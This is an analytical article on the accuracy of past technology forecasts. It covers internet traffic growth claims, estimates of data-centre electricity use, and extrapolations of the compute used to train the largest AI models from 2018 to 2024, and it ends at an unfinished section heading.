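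Removing half of the 53 remaining technologies at random made little difference, so the result does not depend on a few unusual cases. However, this check does not test whether the result holds for technologies that were never in the data. A better defence of the result is that the records include slowdowns and breaks in trend, which count towards the measured errors. The results are therefore a reasonable guide for a technology that has already improved steadily for a decade or more, as computer chips have, but a poor guide to whether a new kind of chip will succeed at all.

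Predictions about new technologies have a worse record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had predicted would be breakthroughs, and judged the forecasts poor. The paper suggested that monitoring rapid improvements in electronic components might work better.

### Grading whole lists of predictions

Lists that forecasters wrote in advance avoid much of the survivor problem, because they also include technologies that never arrived. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges scored all 100 innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000. Their five-point scale ran from a remarkable prediction that came true to "What were they thinking?". A prediction counted as accurate if its average score was at least "a good prediction".

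About 45% of the 100 predictions passed. The figure was about 80% in computing and communications and below 50% in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to computing's sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already under way in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. The comparison is based on few predictions, an average of only 11 in each of the nine fields.

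Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the predictions. If they meant that 90–95% would come true, they were very overconfident. Muehlhauser also had no poll of other experts from 1967 to show how difficult the predictions were.

Studies of forecasting methods have also tended to favour extrapolating trends. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the data did not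 explain why.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended this work to forecasts of ten years or more, in economics and demographics as well as technology. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late.

| Method | Successful forecasts | Success rate |
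|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The table is weaker evidence for extrapolating trends than it appears, because the forecasts came from only 16 documents. Half of the successes in the top row came from a single NASA report, and without it the success rate falls to 19 of 52, or 37%. Almost all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study, which included questions about some unusually ambitious inventions. The differences in the table may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the forecasting methods.

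The effect of the time horizon is also unclear. Fye and colleagues found that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Mullins found success rates of 33–36% for every horizon from ten years to more than 20. The 30% rule makes it easier for long forecasts to count as successes, because a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much higher score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists and engineers to grade them. The average accuracy was 76%. Predictions about sensing, communication and other uses of information scored 87%, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection.

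Most of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 76% and Fye and colleagues' 14% could come from the scoring. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if a technology existed anywhere by 2020, even if it had arrived much earlier, and partial credit if it did only some of what the forecaster expected. They also left out predictions too vague to grade. They did not penalise forecasters for failing to predict important technologies, so a similar study of mid-century science fiction would not have marked it down for missing the microprocessor.

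## Failed extrapolations of internet traffic and data-centre electricity, 1998 to 2020

The price records behind those tests are mostly public, but there is no such record of internet traffic after 1995. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies planned networks around a growth rate that was far too high. Forecasters also repeatedly overestimated how much electricity computers would use, because they assumed it would grow in step with computing. Electricity use began to rise quickly around 2018, and forecasts that it would stay flat were wrong too.

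### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In April 1998, a US Department of Commerce white paper stated that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, citing UUNET, one of the largest carriers of long-distance internet traffic. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in a message that Mauch (2010) quotes, pointed to this paper as an early official version of the claim. According to Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, UUNET's executives were usually talking about the capacity of their own network, not the traffic on the whole internet.

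Traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996. A network engineer who signs as jy (2010) thought that doubling every 9 to 12 months was a reasonable figure for the years that followed, and that the 100-day rate might have been a brief spike as a backlog of new connections went live. Few people could check, because the main American backbone, which the US government had funded and published traffic figures for, closed in 1995, and the private carriers kept their figures private. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, notes that true growth figures took five years to emerge.

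Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, both at AT&T Labs, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. Much of their evidence was circumstantial, but data from individual networks supported the estimate. Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, an updated version of a November 2000 article, reports that traffic on the link from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew by a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its trend, so a lack of capacity had not been hiding much faster growth.

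Odlyzko also showed that the popular claim led to absurd results. At the end of 1994, the American backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied that by

2²⁴ ≈ 17 million,

to about 240 million terabytes a month. Shared among 500 million users, that is 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and were online for less than an hour a day. American backbones actually carried an estimated 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of roughly 10,000.

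Senior people kept repeating the claim even though this check needed no secret data. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that the exchange's traffic doubled about every hundred days, although its own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

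### The overbuilding of optical fibre

A company that believed the claim in 1998 would have made a huge error within three years:

- Doubling every 100 days: 3 × 365 ÷ 100 = 10.95 doublings, or growth of about 1,980-fold
- Doubling every year: 3 doublings, or growth of 8-fold

The first forecast is about 250 times the second. Odlyzko used "doubling" loosely, to mean growth of 70% to 150% a year. Even at 150%, traffic would have grown only 16-fold, and the first forecast would have been more than 100 times too high.

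The growth rate also determined how long spare capacity would last. A network with ten times the capacity it needs fills up in 11 months if traffic doubles every 100 days, but takes more than three years if traffic doubles annually. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network builder Level 3 Communications, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, which he took as proof that the supply of American fibre could not meet demand in the next few years.

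Coffman and Odlyzko write in *Growth of the Internet* that the telecommunications crash of 2000 came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic. Odlyzko thought the myth that traffic was doubling every 100 days had surely helped to inflate the price of optical-networking stocks. The myth doesn't explain all the spare capacity, since some of it was useful. People want pages to load quickly, which requires links that are mostly idle. SWITCH expanded its link to the United States by 165% a year, almost twice as fast as its traffic grew, and its users got better service.

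Coffman and Odlyzko saw reasonable arguments that internet traffic would keep doubling every year through the 2000s. Growth eventually slowed, and worldwide traffic grew a little more than tenfold between 2010 and 2018, or about 1.3x a year.

### The internet's share of electricity in 1999

On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills headlined "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the argument that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, about 8% of American electricity, and that all computers and chips together used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity within a decade. Their evidence included the claim that web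 traffic doubled every three months.

They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and that its user was online for 12 hours a week. That comes to 624 kilowatt-hours a year, but they gave the figure as "about 1,000".

Mills published the detailed calculation in a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association. In December 1999 a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory went through it item by item. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, kept Mills's categories but replaced his assumptions with measurements where they had them:

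| Item | Mills (TWh) | Recount (TWh) | Main corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, not 250 kW |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills counted each website as a server; 0.3 kW each, not 1.5 kW |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Estimated from electricity used per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts with accessories, not 1,000 |
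| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts; typically 7 hours online a week, not 12 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | Most routers draw far less than 1 kW |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | At most 300 kWh per PC, a fifth of Mills's figure |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The recount was about an eighth of Mills's total. It was preliminary, and some entries were rough guesses, such as five websites per server. But every correction lowered the total, and the largest were to quantities people could measure. For example, Berkeley Lab (2001) reported that a Pentium III computer and its monitor together drew 135 watts.

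Mills defended his estimate by citing a 1995 federal survey that had put computers in commercial buildings at 4% of national electricity. His own model gave 6% for all computers that year. Berkeley Lab then made a fuller count of office and network equipment in 1999, whether or not it was connected to the internet, and found that it used 74 TWh, or 2% of American electricity. Adding telephone switching and the manufacture of chips and computers brought the share to about 3%, less than a quarter of Mills's 13%. *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* (Koomey, 2000) also quoted the head of the federal energy statistics agency, who told Congress that growth in electricity sales had slowed from 2.6% a year in the decade before 1995 to 2.1% a year since then. A boom in digital demand on the scale Mills described should have raised the growth rate.

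The memo did not examine the forecast that the digital share would reach half, which started from too high a share and assumed too much growth. Going from 13% to 50% is a 3.8-fold increase, which would have raised the correct starting share of 3% to about 12%. The starting figure therefore caused much of the miss, and the growth rate caused the rest. NASEO (2026), the association of American state energy officials, compares the forecast with data centres' 2% share in 2010. The comparison is a little unfair because Huber and Mills also counted PCs and other equipment outside data centres, but that equipment did not use nearly enough electricity to account for the 48-point gap.

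### The EPA's projection for 2011

The next major American forecast started from a much better count. Congress asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study data centres, and researchers from Berkeley Lab led the work. EPA (2007) multiplied the number of servers, disk drives and network ports by the electricity each used, then added the electricity for cooling and other building equipment. The total for 2006 was 61 TWh, equivalent to a constant load of about 7 GW. This was 1.5% of American electricity use and more than double the figure for 2000.

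The EPA used industry forecasts of equipment sales and recent trends in efficiency to project that consumption would nearly double again by 2011, to more than 100 TWh. A Department of Energy fact sheet implies that the exact projection was 107 TWh, or growth of about 12% a year.

Jonathan Koomey, who had led the reply to Mills, checked the outcome in 2011. His central estimates, as summarised in beSpacific's *Growth in data center electricity use 2005 to 2010*, were that data centres' electricity use had grown by 36% in the United States and 56% worldwide over those five years, after doubling in the previous five. Koomey (2011), in *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*, put data centres at 2% of American electricity use, or about 78 TWh. The EPA's projected trend gives about 96 TWh for 2010, which is 1.2 times that estimate. A 2016 Berkeley Lab count, quoted in Koomey's *Surprise!*,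 implies that data centres used only 67 TWh in 2010, which would make the projection 1.4 times actual use.

Eco-Business' *Data centers' power use less than was expected* attributes the result to the 2008 financial crisis, which reduced demand for computing, as well as to efficiency. Companies had far fewer servers in 2010 than forecasters had expected. Koomey's *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (2011) found that growth in the number of servers had already begun to slow by early 2007, months before the EPA published its report. The EPA's count was more detailed than a simple extrapolation, but its projection still relied on sales forecasts that turned out too high.

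### Scenarios based on traffic

Careful counts take a lot of work, so years pass between them. In the meantime, researchers often take an old total and scale it up with a figure that is easier to find, such as internet traffic. Andrae and Edler (2015) did this for the world's communication technology up to 2030. For data centres, each year's electricity use was

last year's use × growth in traffic × (1 − annual efficiency gain).

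In "On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology: Trends to 2030" (2015), Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler assumed that electricity per unit of traffic would fall by 15% a year in the best case, 10% in the expected case and 5% in the worst. For the years from 2022, they assumed 5% in all three cases, because they thought that gains from Moore's law would become harder to achieve. Data-centre use in 2010 was a little under 200 TWh in every scenario. The forecasts for 2030 were 1,137 TWh in the best case, 2,967 TWh in the expected case and 7,933 TWh in the worst.

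Andrae and Edler's worst case became famous for projecting that communication technology could use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. That figure includes televisions, phones, networks and manufacturing. Data centres account for only about 13% of the world's electricity in the projection, but people often attribute the whole 51% to them. Mytton and Ashtine's *Sources of data center energy estimates* does this. Andrae and Edler called the worst case for data centres "exorbitant" and thought that economics would probably prevent it. According to Data Center Dynamics, Andrae has since revised the predictions down and thinks the widely quoted figures are too high.

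Five years later, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) published a new count of the world's data-centre equipment in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. They found that data centres' electricity use had risen by only 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, while the number of compute instances (separate virtual computers running on physical servers) had grown 6.5-fold. If traffic grew steadily between Andrae and Edler's figures for 2010 and 2030, their formula gives about 260 TWh for 2018 in the best case, 480 in the expected case and 870 in the worst, or 1.3, 2.3 and 4.2 times the 205 TWh that Masanet and colleagues estimated.

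The count is also an estimate. Mytton and Ashtine examined 258 estimates of data-centre energy from 46 publications and found that many relied on the same private market data, which outsiders cannot check. However, a large rise in electricity use could have gone undetected only if the count left out a great many servers or badly underestimated the power they drew.

### How efficiency offset growth

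Electricity use is the product of two quantities:

energy used = work done × energy per unit of work

Forecasters extended the rapid growth of the first but assumed that the second would fall much more slowly than it did. With compute instances as the measure of work, the growth factors from 2010 to 2018 were

6.5 × 0.163 ≈ 1.06.

Energy per instance fell by about 20% a year. Measured by traffic, which grew 11-fold, it fell by about 25% a year. The table applies Andrae and Edler's three rates to the actual growth in traffic:

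| Annual fall in energy per unit of traffic | Energy per unit after 8 years | Total energy after 11-fold traffic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (worst case) | 66% of the original | 7.3 times the original |
| 10% (expected case) | 43% | 4.7 times |
| 15% (best case) | 27% | 3.0 times |
| 25% (outcome) | 10% | 1.06 times |

If they had known the traffic in advance, even their best case would have predicted that electricity use would triple. Traffic is also a poor measure of a data centre's work. Servers and cooling use most of the electricity, and a server can send a lot of video with little computation.

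Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, give better equipment as the first of three main reasons for the fall in energy per instance. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, reports that servers' energy intensity fell by a factor of four and that storage drives' energy per terabyte fell almost tenfold.

Virtualisation, software that lets one physical server run many programs as if each had its own machine, also made a large difference. Companies had often given each program a separate server, which drew power even when it was mostly idle. In 2018 they ran 6.5 times as many instances as in 2010 on only 1.3 times as many servers.

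Finally, companies moved their work from small server rooms to the very large sites of cloud providers, which have better cooling. For every unit of electricity that the computers used, the buildings' total use fell by 25%. Combining this with the growth in servers gives

1.3 × 0.75 = 0.98,

which is already close to the flat total. The improvement in the servers themselves mostly went into doing more work, so the average server's power draw hardly changed.

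### When the flat trend ended

Electricity use stayed flat only because efficiency gains nearly offset the growth in computing. Compute instances grew by about 26% a year while energy per instance fell by 20% a year. If instances had kept growing at that rate but efficiency gains had slowed to 10% a year, electricity use would have grown by 14% a year and nearly doubled in five years.

There were reasons to expect such a slowdown. Moving a program from an almost idle server to a busy one saves a lot of energy, but a company can do it only once. The savings from better cooling and power equipment are also limited. The EPA had found that this equipment used half of all data-centre electricity in 2006, but at a modern site where it uses 10%, even perfect equipment could save at most 10%.

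Koomey and his colleagues wrote in their 2020 count that known efficiency measures could offset the electricity demand from the next doubling of computing if companies and governments kept pursuing them. At the growth rate of 2010 to 2018, that doubling would take three years, so their conclusion applied only until about 2021. Masanet and Lei also warned that demand for AI could outpace efficiency gains in the coming decade. Even while global electricity use was flat, it could grow rapidly in individual countries. Mytton and Ashtine report that data centres in Ireland used 1.2 TWh in 2015 and 3.0 TWh in 2020.

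The forecasts were still nearly flat. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report projected that American data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, 4% more than in 2014. The 2020 count included a projection that data centres worldwide would use 209.6 TWh in 2023, 2% more than in 2018.

In December 2024, Berkeley Lab reported that American data centres had used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, a rise of 18% a year. Servers with AI chips used more than 40 TWh of the 2023 total, up from less than 2 TWh in 2017, so AI accounted for a large part of the increase. If data centres in the rest of the world had used no more electricity in 2023 than in 2018, the global total would have been about 305 TWh, nearly one and a half times the projection.

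The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. Andrae and Edler's best case, again assuming steady traffic growth, gives about 460 TWh for that year. Their scenario was closer to the outcome in 2024 than in 2018, partly because AI servers had added demand that has little to do with internet traffic.

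## Extrapolating the compute of the largest training runs, 2018 to 2024

Part of the new demand for electricity came from training AI models. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing far faster than Moore's law since 2012. OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated that it was doubling every 3.4 months. Forecasts that extended that rate were soon too high by orders of magnitude. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended a much lower rate of 4–5x a year, which fits the largest models of 2023 well, although Epoch AI chose it after those models came out.

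### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's researchers chose 15 AI systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. The list ran from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, to DeepMind's Go-playing programs of 2017, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

The researchers counted operations where they could and otherwise worked from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilisation. They could do both for AlexNet, which took two graphics chips between five and six days:

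2 chips × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet. OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right to within a factor of two or three, accurate enough for a trend spanning more than five orders of magnitude. AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, over 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. OpenAI calculated that a doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold rise. OpenAI's post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* and some early responses use that figure.

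Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5x a year. Better chips contributed, but OpenAI thought most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most training runs from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large runs in the next two years used 10 to 100.

OpenAI wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so there was room to grow for several more years. OpenAI also warned that cost and physics would eventually limit growth, and that nobody could predict when from past trends. It gave no date or range, so nobody can score the post as a forecast.

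A month later, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman went a little further in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*. He told Congress that the company expected the trend to continue, and that existing technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years".

### Extending the rate to GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-4 came out 65 months after it. Extending OpenAI's rate from AlphaGo Zero gives

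- for GPT-3's release in May 2020: 1.6 × 10²³ × 2^(31 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- for GPT-4's release in March 2023: 1.6 × 10²³ × 2^(65 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. The extrapolation is therefore 300 times too high for GPT-3, after two and a half years, and about 4,500 times too high for GPT-4, after five and a half.

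AlphaGo Zero was also an unlucky starting point, because it used far more compute than the fitted line implied for 2017. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), a Georgetown University paper with the same title as OpenAI's post, extended the line to GPT-3's release, where it reached 20,000 petaflop-days, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Working back from that figure implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times as much compute as the line gave for its release date.

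| Starting point | Forecast for May 2020 (FLOP) | Too high by | Forecast for March 2023 (FLOP) | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 9 × 10²⁵ | 300x (2.5 orders of magnitude) | 9 × 10²⁸ | 4,500x (3.7) |
| The fitted line | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.5x (0.7) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 80x (1.9) |

Extrapolating from the trend line is better than extrapolating from the latest record, which may be an outlier, but it still misses GPT-4's training compute by a factor of almost 100. Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors gives reason for caution here, because OpenAI had only about five years of data and the forecast to GPT-4 covers roughly the same length of time.

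### How long could spending keep up?

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the largest experiments would become unaffordable. The calculation needs the growth in cost, which is the growth in compute minus the improvement in price, both in orders of magnitude per year:

- Compute was rising by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year (Carey used the 3.5-month doubling).
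- The price of a given amount of compute was falling by one order of magnitude every 4 to 12 years, or 0.08 to 0.25 a year.
- The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising by 0.78 to 0.95 a year.

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. That is about 2,000 times as much, and the trend would reach it in 3.5 to 4.2 years. If the American government spent 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project, the limit would be $200 billion and the trend could last 4.5 to 5.5 years. (Carey's published figures are a few months longer because of an error in combining the two rates.) Specialised chips that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5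 to 10 years.

Brockman had also told the hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for the next five years. Carey quotes this remark and thought it bold, expecting private companies to have dropped out by then. At OpenAI's rate, compute would grow about 200,000-fold in five years. The compute of the largest known training run grew about 125-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, a slightly longer period.

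Carey's limits were upper bounds, and the trend ended long before anyone reached them. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million, less than Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Companies could have afforded far more in 2020 but chose not to spend it. Spending later grew a great deal, but more slowly than the trend required. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of training runs rose by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from 2009 to 2022. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's total spending on computing was about $30 million in 2017, and the company projects $50 billion for 2026. That 1,700-fold rise would take nine years, while on Carey's assumptions the cost of a single experiment would have risen 2,000-fold in about four years.

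### Did the trend end when OpenAI published it?

Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added recent large models to OpenAI's graph and found less than one doubling in the compute of the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Staying on trend would have required a run with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

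Readers questioned the estimate for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft. DeepMind had written that it trained AlphaStar for 14 days using 16 of Google's AI chips "for each agent". Someone had multiplied this by 600 agents and got 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov thought that the agents had trained in turn, used the numbers in DeepMind's later scientific paper and got 2 × 10²³. Another reader found that this calculation confused chips with circuit boards and lowered the figure to 6 × 10²². The highest and lowest estimates differ 40-fold, which shows how uncertain such data can be. The correction supports Lyzhov's conclusion, because a lower estimate for AlphaStar makes the slowdown clearer.

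Lohn and Musser then repeated the cost calculation with the prices of late 2021. At Google's cloud rates a petaflop-day cost about $450, so the model that the trend line implied for the end of 2021, at just over a million petaflop-days, would have cost more than $450 million. The line then passed the cost of some famous projects in quick succession:

| Date on the trend line | Cost of one training run |
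|---|---|
| October 2022 | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) |
| May 2023 | The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP ($450 billion) |
| June 2026 | The GDP of the United States |

Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, faster than it had recently, the last date would move only to May 2027. The supply of chips set a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI processors a year. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would need every processor in every data centre for three years. Because the trend grows 11.5x a year, a supply ten times larger would delay that date by only about a year.

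They expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest and thought it might already have broken. Elsewhere in the paper they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but their own figures show slower growth. They put the growth from AlexNet to GPT-3 at 600,000-fold over nearly eight years, which is a doubling every 4.8 months.

Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate could not last, but less accurate about what would replace it. They expected progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on large increases in compute, and thought the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors was perhaps the main obstacle to larger models. They did say that growth would probably slow rather than stop. Three years after GPT-3, OpenAI released a model trained with about 67 times as much compute, so the record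 had grown 4.5x a year. A return to doubling every two years would have implied 8 × 10²³ FLOP for March 2023, 1/25 of the actual amount.

One of their illustrations, an imagined "GPT-4" with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, was closer. They calculated that it would need at least 450,000 petaflop-days (3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 probably had far fewer parameters, but Epoch AI's estimate of its compute is about half of theirs, and Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, cites OpenAI's figure of $100 million for its cost.

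### Three eras and two groups of models

Fifteen systems were too few to distinguish a change in the trend from the effect of a few unusual projects. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have reported experiments and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example for its historical importance or for having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers used their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations.

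They divided the history into three eras. Before about 2010, compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law. It then sped up as deep learning spread. From late 2015, starting with an early version of AlphaGo, some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend implied. Sevilla and colleagues treated these large-scale models as a separate group with a growth rate of its own:

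| Period | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All (19) | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5x |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3x |
| September 2015–2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3x |

Moving the first break, the start of the deep-learning era, from 2010 to 2012 gives almost the same doubling time. The boundary between the two groups of models is less certain. The researchers first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then found a threshold that selected the same ones. A model counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. Lower thresholds lengthened the large-scale doubling time only from about 10 months to 12, but the researchers said they were not confident that the two groups were really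 distinct.

The growth rates suggest that the division could not last. If large-scale models were 100 times bigger at the end of 2015 and grew 2.3x a year while the others grew 4.3x, the "regular" models would catch up in about 2023 and then become the larger ones.

The larger dataset also showed that OpenAI had measured growth well for the period it studied. Sevilla and colleagues used 31 models from the years between AlexNet and AlphaZero and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. One explanation is that OpenAI's line ran from ordinary models to a separate group of new large-scale ones, so a one-time jump in budgets looked like steady growth. Another is that a single trend slowed after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the first explanation because it predicted later developments better.

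Several factors could explain the slower growth of large-scale models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting a model across many processors, limited budgets, and large models that companies had kept secret. Because the data included only 16 such models, the apparent slowdown could also have been noise.

### Epoch AI's 2022 projection

Later that year Epoch AI, whose researchers had worked on the paper, extended its trends to 2080 to replace the compute part of a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Epoch AI had to estimate how long compute could keep doubling every six months before growth slowed to the Moore's law rate of one doubling about every 20 months. It updated Carey's affordability calculation and got three scenarios, in which fast growth lasted about 8, 12 or 18 more years. It weighted them at 75%, 20% and 5%, then simulated 10,000 paths with different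 growth rates and dates for the slowdown.

For the largest model of 2025, the median was 10^25.90 FLOP, or 8 × 10²⁵, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. The slowdown makes little difference that early, so a simple calculation comes to the same figure. The record at the start of 2022 was about 10²⁴ FLOP, and three years at 4.3x a year gives

10²⁴ × 4.3³ ≈ 8 × 10²⁵.

This is the growth rate of the regular-scale models. The large-scale rate of 2.3x gives only 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the estimate for GPT-4 two years earlier, even though that rate would seem more natural for forecasting the largest model.

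Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is within the projected range, and the median is 1.6 times higher, a good result for a three-year projection. However, Epoch AI gave a year without a month, and compute grows a lot within a year at this rate. Grok 4, from mid-2025, took more than three times as much compute as the top of the range. Epoch AI called its figures "projections, not predictions" and said it did not expect them to be particularly accurate, mainly because Moore's law might break down. For 2030 the range runs from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a factor of almost 600, most of it due to uncertainty about when the fast growth will end.

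### The 2024 update

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 estimates for models since 2010, up from 98. It also replaced the 0.76 rule with the simpler top-ten definition of a frontier model.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x–11.8x |
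| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | From about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | From about mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |

The overall trend for notable models had held since 2022, although two years of new data were too few to be very confident of this. The frontier growth rate depends heavily on how the frontier is defined, and the old rule would have given 3.7x a year on the same data instead of 5.3x. The number of models included makes little difference, with any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 giving between 5.1x and 5.5x.

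Growth in the compute of frontier models also slowed, which a single rate of 5.3x doesn't show. A trend line with a bend around 2018 (interval late 2016 to mid-2019) fits these models much better than a straight line. In 2023, Lohn had found a similar bend using only models with at least 10% of the previous record's compute, and attributed the slowdown to rising costs and diminishing returns. Lohn also noted that the gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had been about 250, 500 and 1,000 days. Epoch AI suggested, without much confidence, that researchers could scale up quickly at first because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

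Language models are the clearest example of how a fast trend can mislead. Their training compute grew 9.5x a year because they started small and were catching up with the largest models in other fields. They caught up at about the time of GPT-3. Extending the 9.5x trend from GPT-3 would have overestimated the compute of GPT-4 by a factor of 8 and that of Gemini Ultra by a factor of 17.

### Should the AlphaGo models count?

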